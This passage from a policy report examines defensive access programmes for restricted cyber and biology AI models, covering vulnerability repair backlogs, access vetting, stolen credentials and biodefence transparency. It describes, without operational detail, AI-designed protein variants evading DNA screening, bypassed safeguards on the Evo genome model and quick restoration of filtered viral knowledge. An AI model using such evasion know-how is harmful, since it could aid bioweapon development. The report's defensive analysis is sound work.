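An approved OpenAI customer also has to switch on Daybreak before the safeguards are relaxed, so it can keep the ordinary safeguards for its other work. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the customer must connect from network addresses on an approved list.

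In June, *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) contrasted Anthropic's small group of partners with OpenAI's wider distribution. The two programmes have since become more alike. Both now admit individuals to a lower tier within days or after an identity check, and reserve the most dangerous work for approved organisations.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic said in May that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but it gave no total for repairs. It has published more about its own scans of open-source software, which it counts separately. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the May figures for reports and repairs from those scans, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. All the figures in the table are the company's own.

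| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The first row counts every suspected flaw before anyone checks it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls these "candidates". By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review.

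*Illustration 18: clearing the backlog.* In the 164 days between the two dates, maintainers repaired 532 flaws, or about 3.2 a day, while the number of Anthropic's reports rose by about 21 a day. At that rate of repair, the 4,458 unrepaired findings would take nearly four years to clear, even if no more arrived. If half of them turned out to need no repair, it would still take almost two years.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of repairs in May. Many reports were recent, some maintainers repaired flaws without announcing it, and volunteers were already overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down. The first reason has since weakened. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by May, more than 900 of those reports had not led to a repair five months later, though Anthropic has since discarded some findings as duplicates or mistakes.

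The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. The ledger omits details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which might explain some of the difference.

VulnCheck also wrongly treats the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found the flaws first. Anthropic uses "duplicate" there for two of its own findings that turned out to be the same flaw. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives better evidence of rediscovery, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

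Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers exploit few flaws in any case, and some of the others may have gone unexploited only because defenders fixed them first.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic's figures imply that 94% of reviewed findings were real, but this includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers may never fix. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. One project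 can't establish an overall error rate, but Stenberg clearly spent a lot of time on these reports to confirm six minor flaws.

Repairs have gone faster where the software's owner has staff to make them. According to Kumari in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, Anthropic says that Google has patched 62 flaws that an unreleased Claude model found in Chrome. Anthropic also says that business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. The totals may cover very different kinds of flaws, but they suggest that having staff to repair the code can matter more than having the most restricted model.

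OpenAI has also said, according to SiliconANGLE, that its engineers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two serious flaws in Chrome, which Google patched, and three critical flaws in an unnamed database.

Outsiders can check little of this. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic wouldn't release details and was asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this complaint. For each finding listed, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, so anyone can later check that the company hasn't changed it. A fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw was real, and most candidates aren't in the ledger.

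### Who gets left out, and who decides

Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American firms. Hospitals, ports and utilities often have valuable data and weak security, and they can't compete with banks for security staff. Small organisations can now apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic aims to grant within two days. OpenAI accepts requests for subsidised access from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers (OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*). Both offers help organisations that already have someone to use the model.

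Defenders without such staff may be better off receiving the results. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 and get a list of flaws and suggested repairs without instructing the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that security companies will build similar products. Users of these products can't ask the model to write an attack. But a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the arrangement is safe only if customers scan code they own.

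Foreign defenders face further obstacles. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an earlier version of the programme's rules, says that the company considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risks that someone will divert the capability or that an authority will force the applicant to share access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that Anthropic could refuse an honest hospital supplier because of its country's government.

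Critics can reasonably object to private companies making such decisions. The companies publish their criteria, and an applicant that Anthropic refuses can try again after seven days, but the same company decides again. The US government helps review Specialized Access, which provides some outside scrutiny, though a foreign power company may find this no more reassuring. Defenders can also lose access after approval. Baran, in Cyber Security News, describes a period in which defenders lost access to Mythos 5 and Anthropic restored it in phases while working with the US government.

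If governments decided who gets access, the decisions would in principle be more accountable, but probably slower. Publishing the model's weights would avoid the need to choose, but it would also give attackers the same model.

### Incident data, credentials and weights

Some defenders can't send confidential evidence, such as the log of an attack, to an AI company that will keep some of it to look for misuse. In April, Anthropic did not admit organisations that used its zero-retention option, according to its application form, *Cyber Use Case*. It now makes exceptions for some.

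Anthropic is also introducing a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer (Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*). It was not yet generally available by early December. The system would reduce the amount of sensitive material Anthropic holds, but the customer would still send its data to a hosted model, so an organisation that wants to keep its evidence in-house, as Hugging Face did, would need its own model.

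Approved access can leak too. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. The risk is realistic because attackers in an ARTEX campaign have already used stolen keys to pay for other AI services.

*Illustration 19: leaks from a growing programme.* Suppose that each approved user has a 0.5% chance per year of losing a working login to an attacker, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss in a group of *n* users is

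1 − 0.995ⁿ.

The chance of at least one loss in a year is about 12% for an organisation with 25 users, the limit under Specialized Access, and 31% for one with 75, the limit under Red Team Access. If 50 organisations have 25 users each, at least one loss among them is almost certain.

Limits on users help a single organisation, but a large programme has to plan for stolen logins. Physical keys and short-lived credentials make a stolen login harder to use, and the provider can block it after noticing the theft. Stolen model weights are much worse because the provider can't stop the thief from using them. Vetting users doesn't prevent that theft if the attacker breaks into the developer's own systems.

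### What governments could pay for

IAPS wants governments to test models' cyber capabilities, fund defensive research and give local authorities grants, training and ready-made services. Ee and Kraprayoon propose an effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, beginning with energy, water, transport, communications and the software that many sectors share. Researchers would then turn AI models into tools and test them on simulated versions of real systems. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on a similar programme, UPGRADE, to find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

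Governments could create demand for such tools by promising to buy those that meet a set standard. They could also pay for engineers to install them, because a small utility may have nobody who can do it.

American policy has so far focused more on national security agencies. Axios reported in June that President Trump had ordered a partnership programme between these agencies and leading AI companies by October. Its purposes include sharing threat intelligence and testing AI systems together. This may improve national defence, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to repair open-source software.

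Anthropic's August fund for open-source security consists of $35 million in credits for using Claude. Maintainers can use the credits to write and test fixes, but not to pay a reviewer's salary. The company had earlier given $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

*Illustration 20: paying for the repairs.* This estimate uses the 4,458 unrepaired findings from Illustration 18 and the working times from Illustration 16. Checking each finding for an hour at $150 an hour costs about $670,000. If half are genuine and each takes 15 hours to repair, review and release, that work costs another $5.0 million at the same rate, bringing the total to about $5.7 million.

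This cost is small compared with the value of the credits. The true cost could be several times higher, and even with more money, it takes time to train people to know an old program well enough to change it safely. Still, a government could buy a lot of repair work for the price of a modest research programme.

### How long the head start lasts

Mythos reached its first outside defenders in early April. Estimates of when others would match it vary widely.

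| Basis for the estimate | When others match Mythos |
|---|---|
| Lambert's judgement that GLM-5.3 was about as capable | August 2026 |
| UK AISI's measured lag of four to seven months | August to November 2026 |
| Ee and Kraprayoon's lag of about eight months | December 2026 |
| Anthropic's June forecast for other AI companies | December 2026 to June 2027 |

The last estimate includes companies that may keep their models closed, so it isn't a forecast of when attackers will have a comparable model. UK AISI's estimate of the lag is based on earlier models and may not hold for Mythos. Lambert's estimate is the only one based on a particular published model, but it is one researcher's judgement. Based on the published estimates, defenders could expect between four and eight months before an open-weight model caught up.

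That was long enough for Mozilla, which repaired hundreds of flaws in April. But after seven months, open-source maintainers had repaired only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw in open-source software took two weeks to repair on average, but that average excludes flaws that are still waiting to be repaired.

Each maintainer's head start also begins when the report arrives, which may be long after Anthropic's partners first got the model. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos in August, a maintainer who first heard of a flaw in October had no head start. As of 2 November, about 28,000 of Anthropic's candidate flaws had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported to maintainers. Some are probably real flaws that an attacker with a similar model could find before the maintainers learn of them.

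## Biological defence, and protective research that looks offensive

Mozilla used its head start with Mythos to repair hundreds of flaws within a month. Biological defenders can rarely move that fast. A software company can often write and release a patch within days, but showing that a vaccine or treatment is safe and effective in people takes much longer.

### Why biological repairs take longer

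Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. The first volunteers received it in March. No country authorised a fully tested vaccine until December, when Britain approved the one made by Pfizer and BioNTech. About half the world's population had completed a first course by the end of 2021.

A better AI model would mainly speed up the design stage, which was already the shortest. Programmers can test a patch on copies of a program and withdraw it if it fails, but vaccine developers have to recruit volunteers, wait for their immune systems to respond, and then wait until enough of them have been exposed to the disease. Adapting an existing product can save time. In 2009 manufacturers modified an established flu vaccine for a new strain, and American regulators approved it about five months after scientists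 had identified the virus. Diagnostic tests can also be quick to design and slow to deploy. German researchers had a laboratory test for Covid-19 within days of the genome's release, but many countries were short of tests for months.

*Illustration 21: a head start applied to a vaccine.* Suppose defenders get a new biological model immediately and attackers get an equivalent eight months later. If a vaccine takes 11 months to authorise, the formula in Illustration 15 gives an exposure of 0 + 11 − 8 = 3 months before anyone receives a dose. If it takes another year to vaccinate half the population, the other half is exposed for at least 15 months.

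Even this is optimistic, because it assumes defenders know from the first day which disease to prepare for. When a model finds a software flaw, the defender knows exactly what to repair. In biology, an attacker could choose among many agents, and defenders might start on the right vaccine only after an outbreak, in which case their eight-month lead would not have helped them.

Defenders can prepare with measures that work against many agents, such as masks, better ventilation and the screening of DNA orders. They can install air filters without an attacker's AI model, but they may need the same design tools as an attacker to test DNA screening.

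### Testing the screening of DNA orders

Laboratories usually buy custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that this software often missed AI-designed variants of harmful proteins. A variant has a different sequence from the original protein but may do the same thing.

They then ran a larger test with screening companies and biosecurity organisations. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) describes the test. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the researchers used three open-source design models to generate 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins of concern. Another AI program predicted each protein's shape, as a guide to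 whether it might work. The researchers then sent the sequences to four developers of screening software.

The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program caught only about 23% of the variants. After most of the developers updated their software, average detection rose to 72%. It reached about 97% among the variants that looked most likely to work. The overall average was lower because it included many variants that probably would not have worked.

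The team judged which variants might work from computer predictions alone, since it made none of the proteins. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested the same approach in a laboratory with harmless proteins. They found that a variant could have nearly the right predicted shape and still lose its activity. They concluded that current tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. These results make the original gap look less dangerous, although several researchers worked on both studies.

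*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) tested the repaired software against another way of disguising an order. Two of the four programs did well without changes. One of the others missed too many dangerous sequences and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The 5,505 sequences in the main test were mostly variants that at least three of the four programs had already caught in their undisguised form. The results therefore show how well the software detects such variants once they are disguised, but not what share of all AI-designed variants it would catch.

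Wittmann and colleagues also expect this kind of screening to fail if design tools learn to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screening software would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no such software is ready for use.

### What the repair required, and who still lacks it

The study supports part of the argument for defensive access, because the researchers needed AI design tools to test the software against AI-designed sequences. But only a small team needed the tools, and the DNA companies benefited by installing an update. This supports giving access to selected testers more than giving it to every defender.

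It is also an unusually favourable case, because the repairs were to software. Even so, the partners worked in secret for ten months on the tests and repairs, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. That is almost as long as the first Covid-19 vaccines took, though the partners also had to invent the testing method.

A repair protects only against orders that someone screens. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* described most DNA screening as voluntary and uneven. US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have introduced a bill, S. 3741, to make screening mandatory. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. Screening could work without covering every supplier because an attacker who doesn't know which companies screen may avoid them all. Some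 laboratories also own machines that make DNA without a supplier, so the makers of those machines would have to vet their customers.

Real attempts to make malicious proteins seem to be very rare. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that James Diggans, a co-author who works for the DNA company Twist Bioscience, put the number of people who have tried at "close to zero". Nearly every alarm is therefore false, and a company that checks each one pays for staff who may never find an attacker. That helps explain why some suppliers don't screen voluntarily.

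### Publishing the study without publishing the sequences

To find the gap, the researchers had to create thousands of sequences that might help someone exploit it. A software security researcher who writes a sample attack has a similar problem, but can usually publish it once most users have installed the patch. The sequences could stay dangerous for longer, because some suppliers don't screen at all and future design tools may make them easier to improve.

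Secrecy also made the work hard to check. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because its description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The researchers then divided their data and code into tiers by level of danger. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive tiers. Applicants state their identity, employer and purpose, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running, and there are rules for releasing material once the danger has passed.

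This lets some outsiders check the results, which full secrecy would have prevented. It works less well for a researcher whose government or employer the committee doesn't trust. Vetting users for restricted cyber models has much the same problem. The arrangement also protects only the study's own material. The design tools remain public, so someone with enough skill could try to repeat the work without asking IBBIS.

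### Biological models too small to find from outside

A foreign government could develop a biological design tool without building anything that looks like a large AI data centre. Even the largest biological models need far less compute than a leading language model. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and processed about 9.3 trillion tokens in training, each token being one letter of DNA. The formula in Illustration 5 gives

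6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about a ninth of the compute behind the largest Chinese language models of 2026. Smaller biological models need much less.

*Illustration 22: three biological computing jobs.* The first two rows use the chip speed assumed in Illustration 1. The second row is for a hypothetical protein model with 3 billion weights, the largest size Maiwald and colleagues tested, trained on a trillion tokens. The last row gives the time they measured for restoring the viral knowledge that a developer had filtered out of such a model.

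| Job | Compute | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 65 days |
| Training the smaller protein model | 1.8 × 10²² FLOP | 100 | 5 days |
| Restoring filtered viral knowledge | Not needed for the estimate | 1 | 12 to 20 hours |

In 2023 the US government set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because they need so little compute. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general one, and a hundred chips could reach it in 29 days. A site with so few chips looks like an ordinary building from outside, so satellites could not have enforced the rule, and it depended on developers to report themselves. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

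A programme may be able to adapt a published model instead of training one from scratch. Scientific American reports that researchers used an open-source genome model to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that others have already adapted the model. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says that only a handful of biological design tools, including the Evo series, have safeguards, and that users have already bypassed those of the first Evo model. The techniques that make chatbots refuse dangerous requests transfer poorly to biological models, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

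Verifiers would have to look for other evidence, such as laboratory construction, equipment purchases and staff testimony. Most of this evidence also exists in a genuine biodefence programme.

### How protection can look like preparation

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Suppose a government secretly studies how an enemy might make a biological weapon, in order to develop a defence. A rival learns about the work but not its purpose, and begins similar research as a precaution. The first government then takes the rival's research as proof of the threat. Neither government may want a weapon, but both now know more about how to make one. According to the theory of distinguishability, the dilemma should be severe in biology because defensive and offensive research look so alike.

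*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 4 September 2001) disclosed a set of secret American projects that imitated the main steps a state or terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal. Officials said the aim was to understand the threat. One project was a small germ factory in Nevada, built from commercially available materials. According to The American Prospect's sidebar to *The Invisible Enemy*, the government apparently planned to produce only harmless substitutes there, to see how easily others could make the real thing. In another project, the CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet that it feared was for sale. A third was a plan to make a modified germ and test whether the military's vaccine still worked against it.

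Many experts thought the projects broke at least the spirit of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Some projects are easier to defend under the treaty's text than others. It bans biological agents in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so testing a vaccine can be legal. It separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, without mentioning protection. A copy of a bomblet is therefore harder to justify, though the CIA could say it designed the copy for testing, not use.

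Foreign governments could not check these explanations because the convention has no inspectors. Members had spent years negotiating a protocol with mandatory declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, six weeks before the disclosures. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence and commercial secrets. A rival could reasonably have wondered whether the United States rejected it partly to protect the secret projects.

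Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but its permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories were for public health. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed investigation. The accusation had little support, but there was no standing inspectorate to examine the laboratories and report its findings.

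American biodefence has also become harder for outsiders to follow. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes how spending grew enormously after the 2001 letter attacks, and how work once confined to military agencies spread to many others. More laboratories now do research that a foreign analyst might misread. But Drew Endy of Stanford warns, in Ticong's account, that attention to software flaws could distract from the danger of secret state weapons programmes. The Soviet Union ran one behind a civilian organisation for years after signing the convention, so foreign suspicion is sometimes justified.

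The Microsoft-led study could have looked suspicious. A foreign intelligence service that discovered it in 2024 would have found an American company secretly generating tens of thousands of variants of harmful proteins and testing whether they could pass security checks. It might also have learned that a biosecurity official from the National Security Council had advised the researchers not to distribute their early paper. All of this had an innocent explanation, but the researchers' working fix for those checks, which was the evidence for it, didn't become public until October 2025.

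### What would reassure a foreign observer

Governments could make protective research easier to recognise in several ways, each of which gives a foreign observer different evidence.

| Remedy | What the observer would learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the project | Where the work happens, who pays for it and its stated purpose | Whether the declaration is true and complete |
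| Outside review | That independent experts saw the details and accepted the purpose | Whether the experts saw everything |
| Sharing the results | That the work produced protection others can use | Whether there are other results that nobody shared |
| Testing on harmless substitutes | That this test did not require the dangerous agent | Whether staff later use the same equipment or method with a real one |

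Members of the convention agree to declare their biodefence programmes each year, but many file nothing and nobody checks the forms. Even an unchecked declaration would have helped the United States in 2001, because the news reports about the Nevada factory would then have confirmed its account instead of exposing a secret.

How convincing an outside review is depends on who the reviewers are. An American committee might satisfy Congress but would do little to convince Moscow or Beijing. An international body such as IBBIS is better placed, though it reviews requests for data from a finished study and has no power to inspect a laboratory. A government may also refuse outside reviewers because the details of its programme would show them which attacks the country cannot yet stop.

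Shared results can be the most persuasive evidence of defensive intent if other countries benefit from them. DNA companies around the world adopted the repaired screening software, which would make little sense as part of a plan to evade it. Vaccines are more ambiguous, since a state preparing an attack would also want to protect its own soldiers and population, and could share one vaccine while keeping another secret.

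*Illustration 23: how much reassurance the evidence provides.* Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has a weapons project. If 90% of protective laboratories declare their work, but 60% of weapons laboratories also do so as cover, a declaration lowers the probability only to

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 7%.

If instead the laboratory shares a useful defence with other countries, and 80% of protective laboratories but only 20% of weapons laboratories would do that, the probability that it is a weapons laboratory falls to about 3%. Evidence is more reassuring when producing it would hinder a weapons programme.

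Using harmless substitutes makes research safer but not necessarily less suspicious. The Nevada factory still alarmed experts, because equipment that can produce a substitute may also be able to produce a weapon. The tests by Ikonomova and colleagues are easier to interpret, because the team published its framework and offered its test proteins as a benchmark for other laboratories. Substitutes can also mislead defenders if the dangerous protein behaves differently.

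Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing how to strengthen it. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures should cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and equipment. Declarations could, for example, include government projects that train or test biological models, which outsiders are unlikely to notice. Governments could declare such a project when it starts, revealing that they are looking for a weakness, but withhold sensitive details, such as where the weakness is, until it is fixed.
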